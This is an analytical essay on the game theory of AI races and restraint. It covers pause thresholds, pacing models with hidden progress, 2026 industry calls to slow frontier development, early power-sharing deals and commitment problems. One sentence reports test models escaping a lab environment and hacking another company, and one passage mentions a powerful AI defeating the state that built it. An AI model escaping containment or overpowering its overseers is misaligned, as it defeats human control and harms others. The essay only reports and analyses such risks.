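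Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a disaster would have to be for states to pause rather than race. In their model, two states choose between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. Four variables determine the outcome: the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about what it takes to build it. The costs below are for two equally capable states and are given as multiples of the value of a safe win.

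| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best even if the rival races above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The game between the two thresholds in each row is a Stag Hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. More uncertainty makes a sprint less decisive, so it lowers both thresholds.

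Unequal states can end up in a fourth world, Subversion, where the leader prefers to pause but the laggard keeps racing because the gap between them is wide. With a gap of 0.3, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner-takes-all prize, the leader is 95% likely to win if both pause, so it prefers to pause even if a catastrophe would do no harm beyond the loss of the prize. The laggard keeps racing unless the harm from a catastrophe is at least 3.9 times the value of a safe win.

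The low thresholds apply to an unusual kind of pause, so they may be less encouraging than they look. If both states in the model pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. A state that pauses alone also keeps some chance of winning. This is more like a slower, careful race than a moratorium. A real moratorium would prevent either state from winning while it lasted, which might please a state that expected to lose but not one that expected to win. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium at present, though they see growing alarm among experts and governments as a sign that this room is widening.

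### A race in which rivals can slow down

In these one-off choices, nobody can respond to a rival's moves along the way. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a firm's top speed.

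There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, at a rate that may rise with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until one happens, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level at the threshold advance with it. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader decides when to wait.

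The results are easiest to follow if the disaster rate is the same at every distance above the threshold. Profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when both firms race than when both pace. If the disaster rate is below that figure, either firm would gain by abandoning a pacing agreement for good. If a leader's rival will race no matter what, slowing to the speed of the threshold reduces the leader's growth by (1 − *g*)α and keeps it safe only until the rival catches up. Slowing is therefore worthwhile only if the disaster rate is higher than (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

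| Disaster rate | Strategies that can be equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

If the unit of time is a year, a rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in the first year. The cutoff is that high because profits grow very fast in the example. If α exceeded β by only 0.2, the lower cutoff would be 0.1, or about a 10% chance a year. When the disaster rate rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a constant rate that would make racing equally valuable, and the same cutoffs apply.

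The middle range resembles the Stag Hunt. In one example, a firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up. If the rival will then slow too, both firms are permanently safe and both gain. If the rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races. A firm therefore can't bring about mutual slowing merely by slowing first.

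Below the lower cutoff, both firms make more money by racing than by pacing, so they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Racing leaves everyone else worse off. In this model, disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about the harm to society. An agreement between the firms therefore would not remedy a purely commercial race at moderate risk, since neither firm wants one.

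Faster safety research makes pacing easier, mainly because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. But firms may still race, even if safety advances almost as fast as they can. The pacing strategy also fails to restrain the leader when capabilities are already far above the threshold, because the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. If the firms agree to pace too late, both may be unwilling to start.

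### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by keeping a firm's progress hidden and unprofitable for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can then race unnoticed for the whole delay. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm that cheated keeps its lead and the higher profits that come with it.

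In the middle range, where either strategy can be an equilibrium, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate, the formula gives these limits on the delay.

| Disaster rate per year | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 weeks |
| 0.7 | 10 weeks |
| 0.9 | 32 weeks |

The number of weeks is only illustrative, but the general pattern is that the less the firms fear disaster, the sooner they must be able to see each other's progress for pacing to last. No amount of openness is enough if their fear is below the lower cutoff, while pacing survives any delay if it is above the upper one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. What such evaluators, or monitoring hardware, could detect is a separate problem.

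This result is compatible with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about information, because teams in their 2016 model choose once and cannot react to each other. A team that learns a rival is close behind can use this only to decide how much safety to sacrifice to stay ahead. When rivals can respond, they can also punish a team that they learn has sped up, and the prospect of punishment discourages cheating. Openness is therefore safest when the parties also have an agreement they can enforce against each other.

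### Does a race for dominance defeat itself?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a safety treaty would not survive. He expects a lead of months to be decisive, so any arms control arrangement "seems extremely unstable" to him. He thinks breaking out would be too easy and the fear that others were about to do so too strong.

Katzke and Futerman accept his premise of a decisive military advantage but argue that it makes racing a bad idea. To benefit from a race, a state would have to overcome three dangers. First, its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack before it was finished. They would hold back only if they didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or thought they could still win. Second, the state might lose control of the AI. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state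 that made it, and a race leaves less time to prevent this. Third, even if the system could be controlled, those in charge of it would gain so much power at home that democratic checks might not survive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for a Stag Hunt, in which states race only if they expect others to.

The argument is strong against anyone who wants to race to protect a democracy, but weaker against the people who would run the project, since some of them may see unchecked power at home as a benefit. It also assumes that states care most about survival. A government that wanted to dominate others, or was confident that it could control its AI, might reasonably decide to race. Even in a trust dilemma, a state that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race too, so Aschenbrenner's point about fear doesn't depend on his being right about the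 payoffs.

In the formal models, a treaty fails if acceleration greatly improves the odds of winning, the gap between first and second place is huge, cheating can stay hidden for a long time, and disaster is unlikely or not much worse than losing. He believes most of these things about superintelligence, and if all of them are true, his conclusion follows. But in every one of these models, the danger of such a powerful technology weakens his case that restraint is unstable, and he gives that danger too little weight. A high shared risk can make restraint rational in the models, but this does not establish that two suspicious governments would achieve it.

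### The calls for pacing in 2026

AI companies have become a test case. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories said that every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

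In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. In 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how they might fail, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could reduce the risk substantially.

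John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another lab, said the July statement helped establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate, which is valuable in a Stag Hunt. But endorsements alone are weak evidence of what a company will do. In the earlier example with a 20% risk, a party that has already decided to build gets −1.0 if its rival holds back and −1.8 if the rival builds too. It would therefore call for restraint whether or not it planned to hold back itself.

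Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence, and there have been some. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the next one's capabilities, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

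OpenAI has so far responded mostly with proposals. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become. The company also offered perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick for pacing, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*. Both firms have accepted outside evaluators with employee-like access, which Fudenberg and Koh recommend as the remedy for hidden progress.

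As of early December 2026, Anthropic has slowed one training run, but the wider limits that its chief executive, Amodei, wants still need legislation, which he says is the only way to ensure widespread compliance. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors verify how companies use their computing power and that a cap limit the share used for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

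A US law would not bind China, which has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If that is right, the formal models overstate how much a leader would lose by slowing alone, because in them the follower advances at full speed whatever the leader does. A slower leader would leave its followers less to copy, and ChinaTalk expects that limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

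Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier”, Part 2*, replies that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Their disagreement is mostly about how long safety will take. The American lead might allow a delay of a year or so, particularly if China also slows, but not one of many years. Amodei also wants governments to seek agreement with China eventually, though NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he insists any agreement deal with the risk of secret cheating.

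## Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

An agreement to slow down doesn't settle what happens to the side that comes second. Rivals could settle that separately by agreeing now on how to divide the gains, whoever gets there first. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to insuring a house against lightning. The owner and the insurer both gain from a contract made before the storm, but no insurer will sell one after lightning has struck. Similarly, two states can protect each other against losing while neither knows which will prevail, but once they know, the winner no longer needs that protection.

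*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his advice to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit most. It also notes a drawback, which is that few people at that stage think the project important enough to negotiate over. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, favoured an "insurance-like scheme" to redistribute some of the gains. *Law-Following AI 3* describes a version in which the two leading nations refrain from racing and split the economic benefits.

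A related proposal, which *Windfall Clause* also traces to Bostrom's book, is for AI firms to pledge a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that firms need a reason to join and must find such pledges credible. Forethought's paper quantifies the incentive to join.

### The 10,000-unit example

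The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. A side with probability *p* of winning has an expected utility of

*p* × log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − *p*) × log₁₀(1) = 4*p*,

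and its certainty equivalent is therefore 10⁴ᵖ units.

At even odds, each side would value a guaranteed 10², or 100 units, as much as the chance to win all 10,000. An even split would give each side 5,000, fifty times as much. The two sides together need only 200 units to prefer a deal, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. Each side's share could therefore fall anywhere from 1% to 99% of the total.

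A side prefers a guaranteed 5,000 units to the gamble if log₁₀(5,000), about 3.70, is at least 4*p*, so *p* can be at most 0.925. The same limit applies to the rival's chance, 1 − *p*, so *p* must also be at least 0.075. An even split therefore suits both sides only if each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range they can still agree, but only on a division that favours the leader.

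| Chance that the US wins | US needs at least | China needs at least | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

In the last row, the United States will not accept less than 91% of everything, and China would be better off with 2 units than with no deal.

The gain disappears if utility is linear. Each side then values the gamble at its average result, 10,000*p* + (1 − *p*). The two averages always add up to 10,001, one more than the 10,000 units a deal would divide, because in the example the loser keeps 1 unit while the winner gets 10,000. Parties with linear utility gain from a deal only if it saves something that a struggle would destroy, as in Powell's model.

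### What waiting costs

Forethought argues that both sides should want a deal as early as possible, even if one is already ahead. On average, news will not change today's estimate of *p*, because the estimate already reflects everything the two sides expect to learn. But a shift in the odds away from even shrinks the amount left to bargain over by more than an equal shift toward even enlarges it. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and news will soon change that to 95% or 65% with equal probability. The amount left to bargain over is 8,409 units today. After the news it will be 3,688 or 9,577, an average of 6,632.

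This drop overstates the loss from waiting, because the sides can still divide the same 10,000 units later if they sign before one of them has won. If they always split the amount left to bargain over equally, the United States would get 5,789 units today and either 8,154 or 5,186 after the news. It values that prospect at about 6,500 units, so it would rather wait. China would get 4,211 today and either 1,846 or 4,814 after the news, a prospect it values at only about 2,980.

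Forethought acknowledges that the leader has a reason to hold out, but says the weaker side can offer it better terms for signing now. That works here, since both sides would do better with a deal that gives the United States between about 6,500 and 7,020 units today than by waiting. But this range is narrow, and a slightly overconfident leader would turn down offers within it. The serious danger is that the two sides keep putting off the deal until one of them has won.

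A LessWrong reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the paper, doubted that agreements must be made early or not at all. Some winners might work out afterwards what insurance everyone would have wanted and provide it anyway, like an insurer that compensates uninsured people whose houses burned down. But such a winner would need the same unusual decision theory that might lead a sole ruler to fund common goods, so a signed agreement seems more reliable.

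### How much the parties dislike risk

Bostrom and colleagues think most people would much rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. That is plausible for ordinary people, but governments and the heads of AI projects may differ. Returns to wealth could also diminish less in future than they do now. *Superintelligence 28* gives the example of resources that buy extra time to live, whereas today they buy entertainment that people have no time to enjoy.

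Treaties offer some evidence that governments try to protect themselves against uncertain outcomes. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested a model of treaty design on a random sample of international agreements. As the model predicted, states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk. However, few treaties put a government's survival at stake.

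A deal is possible even if only one side dislikes risk. If the United States had linear utility and China logarithmic, at even odds the United States would demand at least about 5,000 units and China would accept as little as 100, leaving about 4,900 to bargain over. The side that minds risk less can hold out for more of that 4,900 because it has less to fear if talks fail.

Forethought describes a similar trade that depends on how large the total turns out to be. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, with equal probability. Annie's utility is linear and Bob's is logarithmic. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if there is a boom, and she agrees to pay him 8 if there isn't. His certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5 units, and hers rises from 55 to 66. Partners in a joint AI project could make the same trade, with the less risk-averse partners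 guaranteeing the others a minimum in return for a larger share if the project is a large success.

### Disagreement about the odds

In the main example, the two sides agree on their chances, but real rivals may each think they are more likely to win. The table shows what happens if each side puts its own chance at 70%. It also adds a square-root curve, which lies between the other two and makes four times the resources worth twice as much.

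| Utility | Value of the gamble if both say 50% | Value to each if each expects to win at 70% | Left to bargain over at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | 631 | 8,738 |
| Square root | 2,550 | 4,942 | 116 |
| Linear | 5,000 | 7,000 | nothing (4,001 short) |

With logarithmic utility, this much optimism hardly matters, because a deal is possible unless both sides are more than 92% sure of winning. With square-root utility, both sides only just prefer an even split to fighting. With linear utility, they will fight unless the contest would destroy about 29% of the prize. Whether overconfidence prevents a deal therefore depends on the shape of the utility curve, which nobody has measured for any government. The logarithm is a convenient assumption that may make the argument look stronger than it is.

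A deal can also be easier to reach when governments disagree about what a fair moral inquiry would conclude. OscarD, who preferred a single joint AI, suggested in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that it be trained on both Western and Chinese moral texts and allowed to act on its conclusions. If each government sincerely believes that a fair inquiry would vindicate its own values, each expects to get most of what it wants, so the deal looks better to both than any division of resources. But at least one of them would be disappointed and might then try to get out of the deal.

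### A harsh winner and a deal that holds

The example also assumes that the winner leaves the loser almost nothing. If both sides expected any winner to keep 9,000 units and leave 1,000, out of goodwill or for the sake of trade, the gamble at even odds would be worth as much to each as a guaranteed 3,000. Both would then prefer an even split only if each side's chance of winning was between about 27% and 73%. The more generous the sides expect a winner to be, the less they will concede for a guarantee. They will also concede less if they doubt that anyone can achieve dominance.

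Enforceability is the hardest premise to meet, because once a side is sure of winning, it can get 10,000 units by breaking an agreement that gives it 5,000. A reader of the newsletter version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* thought it dangerous to expect the stronger party to keep its word. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that AI could help enforce such a deal, and notes that the parties can accept some chance of failure.

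How confident a side must be that a deal will hold before signing it depends on what that side gives up by relying on it. If a broken deal returned both sides to their original odds of winning, any chance of success would make it worth signing. But a side that slowed its own programme because it trusted the deal would be worse off if the other side broke it. If betrayal cut its chance of winning from 50% to 20%, it would have to be at least 41% confident that the deal would hold.

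### Signing before anyone understands the prize

Early agreements require people to trade things away before they can judge what those things are worth. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for shares of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became very rich. A government that enters an early agreement could make the same mistake on behalf of its whole population.

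O'Keefe (2019), in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, separates three kinds of ignorance. The parties may not know which of several outcomes will occur, as with a coin toss. They may not know what the possible outcomes are, as with a die that has an unknown number of sides. Or they may know what is coming but have no experience of it. A treaty can set terms for each outcome the parties can foresee, but not for outcomes that nobody has imagined.

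He therefore recommends that the parties leave some decisions to people who will know more, but limit those decisions in advance. They can write broad standards into the agreement, provide for renegotiation or appoint an arbitrator. For example, a 1994 model contract for oil and gas exploration in Qatar required the parties to renegotiate if new laws changed the contractor's finances, and to maintain the contract's "economic equilibrium". Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on the forum, wondered whether the parties could fix only the general principles of exchange and trust wiser successors to interpret them fairly. This depends on the successors being fair, and a side that has become dominant will probably have the most influence over how the principles are interpreted.

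Forethought proposes several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals:

- a test that only people who understand the stakes can pass
- a clause that voids the deal if a future AI model, which the parties choose in advance, judges that they made it unwisely
- a cap on how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps 10%

A clause that voids foolish deals has to distinguish deals that were foolish when signed from deals that later turned out badly for one party. The clause is riskiest in agreements between great powers, where the stakes are highest, because the winner will always be worse off for having signed and will have a strong incentive to call the deal foolish.

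A cap works much better. Suppose the two powers agree that the winner will give the loser 1,000 units, a tenth of the total. At even odds, this raises the value of each side's prospects from 100 units to about 3,000. It gives each side 87% of the utility gain from an even split, because the first units matter most. A leader would accept the cap until its chance of winning passed 98%, compared with 92% for an even split. It would also have less to gain by breaking the agreement later. If utility were linear, neither the cap nor an even split would benefit either side.

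The cap still leaves a prize worth racing for, although the gap between first and second place shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to about 10. Michael Dickens objected on the forum that two governments able to cooperate this closely should instead agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. A sharing deal might make such a delay easier to agree on, because each side would have less to fear from coming second. But the technology would be no less tempting. In the example, an even split takes each side from 10 units to 5,000, and both might be impatient to get there.

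### Agreements that expire

States could also put a time limit on the deal. Forethought suggests that a first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commit the parties to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth to them. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, found that most of the international agreements in her sample have a finite duration, including more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

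As the agreement nears its end, both sides have a reason to race for position, because whoever is stronger when it expires will get better terms. Forethought warns that this might cause the original deal to unravel. If one side had a 95% chance of winning by the time the agreement expired, an equal division of the amount left to bargain over would give it 8,154 units and its rival 1,846. Provided they reach a second agreement, two sides with equal hopes of being the stronger one would value that prospect at about 3,880 units each. This is less than the 5,000 that a permanent even split would give them but far more than the 100 they could expect with no deal.

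The parties might not agree. O'Keefe cites an arbitral tribunal's ruling that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree". He proposes a default rule that protects the weaker side, such as a heavy payment from the stronger one if the talks fail. The parties could also keep the old division in force until both agree to change it. Under either rule, they have less to gain from racing for position before the talks, provided the stronger side still obeys it. But the second rule lets either side block any change, so both are again committing themselves before they know what they are giving up.

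A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, proposes sharing power continuously so that no winner has to hand anything over later. A joint US–China laboratory would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a state with 10,000 times less computing power could run only 10,000 times fewer copies. This would suit rivals who doubt that a winner would ever share what it had promised, but they would have to share their most valuable technology immediately, while each might still hope to win alone.

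### Countries outside the deal

Forethought's general case for early deals is that they improve the prospects of everyone involved and hurt nobody else. This is hard to accept when the deal is a treaty that divides all future resources between two countries that together have about a fifth of the world's people. Forethought argues that two dominant powers would at least allow more diversity than one. That is a good answer if somebody is bound to dominate, but a poor one for countries that would otherwise have kept their independence. A deal between the two strongest powers could make it less likely that those countries stay independent.

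Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that everyone share in the benefits. They estimate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it could give every person $40,000 a year. The two powers in the 10,000-unit example would also give up little by including everyone else. If they set aside 1,000 units for others and kept 4,500 each instead of 5,000, each would lose less than a twentieth of one tenfold step.

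Even if accommodating outsiders would require little of the leaders, they might not do it, since the outsiders have nothing to threaten them with. MacAskill's *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026) would include more countries in the negotiations. Nations that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates to draft treaties on matters such as the ownership of space resources and the protection of democracy, before differences in power became irreversible. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* looks for ways in which France, the UK, the EU or any other willing states could start such cooperation themselves. These states have as much reason to hurry as the weaker of two rivals, because the leaders will value their consent only while the leaders still need partners.

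## Why a party that is gaining power cannot make believable promises

An agreement made early has to hold while one side pulls ahead. The side that expects to become stronger would like to promise the other a good share later in return for peace now, but both know it will gain by breaking the promise once it is strong. The other side may therefore prefer to attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

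*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the standard model of this commitment problem. Two states divide a prize in each period, and the winner of a war controls the prize from then on. One state's chance of winning will rise after the first period, and it will then demand as much as the other would concede without a fight. The most it can offer beforehand is the whole prize for the first period. If that doesn't make up for the declining state's poor terms in all later periods, the declining state attacks immediately, even though neither state misjudges the other's strength or motives and both would prefer some fixed division to war.

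A declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no attack. In Fearon's example, the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq would not have invaded the United States after conquering Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given it great leverage. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. A Russian promise to hold back there would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. This fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

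An attack of this kind is preventive. Levy, a political scientist, distinguishes preventive attackers, who want war soon because they expect to face worse conditions later, from preemptive attackers, who don't want war but feel they have no choice.

### A two-period version

Two periods are enough to show how large the fall in power has to be. The prize is worth 1 today and *V* in the future. A is losing power to B, so A's chance of winning a war falls from *p* today to *q* later. The winner of a war controls the prize from then on, but the war destroys a share *d* of its value. If A fights today, its expected payoff is *p*(1 − *d*)(1 + *V*).

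Suppose instead that A waits, and that B makes the offer in the second period. As in the one-period model, B will concede only A's fallback payoff, which is now *q*(1 − *d*)*V*. B can make waiting more attractive by handing over the whole of today's prize. It can promise more than that, but A would be relying on a promise that B will have no reason to keep. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *Vq*(1 − *d*), and A fights when

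*p*(1 − *d*)(1 + *V*) > 1 + *Vq*(1 − *d*).

In this example, *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1. If *V* is 1, fighting is worth 0.9, which is less than today's prize alone, so A does not fight however far its power will fall. If *V* is 10, A fights if *q* is below about 0.44. If *V* is 100, A fights if *q* is below about 0.494, so a fall of just over half a percentage point is enough to make it fight.

The larger the future prize, the smaller the shift in power that leads to war. B, the rising side, can hand over today's prize now, but that prize is trivial compared with what A stands to lose later. A technology expected to multiply the world's wealth would have this effect, because everything B owns today would be poor compensation for leaving A in even a slightly weaker position afterwards.

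These payoffs are linear, but the problem remains when each additional unit is worth less than the last. In the earlier example, where the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, a side with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning values its prospects at 100 units. If its chance of winning falls to 40%, that value drops to 40 units, and its rival has only 10 units to offer today as compensation.

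### Who gets what peace saves

B did so well in the second period because it made the offer and kept everything saved by avoiding war. If A could claim that saving, it would get *V*[*q*(1 − *d*) + *d*] in the second period instead of *Vq*(1 − *d*). The table shows how many percentage points A's chance of winning must fall before A prefers to fight today, again with *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1.

| Value of the future | B keeps the later saving | They split it evenly | A keeps the later saving |
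|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A never fights | A never fights | A never fights |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 6 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 6 | 11 |

If A keeps the later saving, the necessary fall is always at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or about 11 points here, however large the future is. Powell gets this limit in his 2006 version of Fearon's model, where the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a share of everything, including the future. In Fearon's original, the rising state makes the demands and war causes a fixed, one-time loss, which becomes negligible beside a long enough future. Even a small shift therefore leads to war if the states care enough about the future. Either of Fearon's assumptions alone would make small shifts dangerous, so Powell's limit depends on changing both.

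Bargaining power also determines whether a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Here the future is worth 100.

| Share that war destroys | B keeps the later saving | They split it evenly | A keeps the later saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 6 | 12 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 22 | 44 |
| 50% | 1.5 | A never fights | A never fights |

If B keeps all of what peace saves, a 1.5-point fall in A's chance of winning is enough to make A fight, even when war would destroy half of everything. The destruction hardly deters A because peace would leave it no better off than an equally destructive war fought later at worse odds. A rising power that wants to avoid a preventive attack should therefore want its rival to have some real leverage after the shift in power, and might do well to provide it.

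### Powell's general condition

For larger shifts in power, it no longer matters who makes the offers. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proves that if the power shift exceeds the bargaining surplus, the game has no equilibrium in which the parties are certain to avoid conflict, even though each knows everything about the other. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could secure by force today. The power shift is the increase from one period to the next in what the rising side could secure by force.

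B will never accept less in the future than it could then secure by force, so the most A can get by waiting is the total minus that amount. If A can secure more than this by force today, no peaceful plan satisfies both sides.

In the example with *V* = 100, the total is 101 and each side could secure 45.45 by fighting today, which leaves a surplus of 10.1. If B's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 62%, B will be able to secure 55.8 later. That increase of 10.35 is larger than the surplus, so conflict is unavoidable. If B's chance will rise only to 60%, the increase is 8.55, which is smaller than the surplus, so peace is possible if A gets enough of what the two sides save by not fighting later.

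The condition covers any costly use of power, including coups and rigid laws. Powell applies it to models by other political scientists and economists in which a party that is temporarily strong uses its strength before it fades. In one, a rich elite launches a coup during an economic crisis because the poor majority will not keep its promise of low taxes once the crisis ends. In another, rebels fight while a government is temporarily weak. In a third, a party that holds office but rarely wins elections protects its policies with cumbersome procedures, although it would keep the policies flexible if it could trust its opponents not to repeal them.

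A party that has lost its power can't punish a rival for cheating, so the prospect of meeting again doesn't make the rival's promises believable. The threat of punishment works when the same situation keeps recurring, as in a repeated game. But power doesn't shift in such a game, and Powell shows that his condition can never hold there. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Tit-for-tat can't protect them because the one who is betrayed would be dead and unable to retaliate.

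### Shifts that come from bargaining itself

Powell also argues that power shifts when a state chooses to negotiate, because this gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, and striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points, every division leaves at least one side better off attacking. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone cause many wars. In July 1914, European leaders thought the advantage was very large, yet their countries had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mainly narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

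A concession can also shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. In a later model by Fearon, states can avoid such a war if each transfer of territory changes the military odds only slightly, because they can then adjust the terms in small steps. But giving up a mountain pass or a river crossing may change the odds all at once. Handing over the weights of a powerful AI system would be an even clearer case of a sudden shift, since a rival has either a working copy or none.

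Even when the balance of power between two states is steady, power may shift between factions within one of them. Powell considers a faction that is more likely to stay in office after a victorious war than after a settlement. Suppose that its state has an even chance of winning, that war destroys a tenth of the prize, and that whoever governs must give the other faction a fifth of the state's resources. If the governing faction has a 50% chance of staying in office after a settlement but a 90% chance after a victory, it will settle only for about 67% of the prize, but the other state will concede no more than 55%. The people in charge of a national AI project might also demand more than a rival would concede if their own positions depended on winning.

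Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If two patient states must each year spend more of their resources on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them will prefer to fight. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A long technological standoff could become dangerous in the same way.

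### Bargaining over the sources of power

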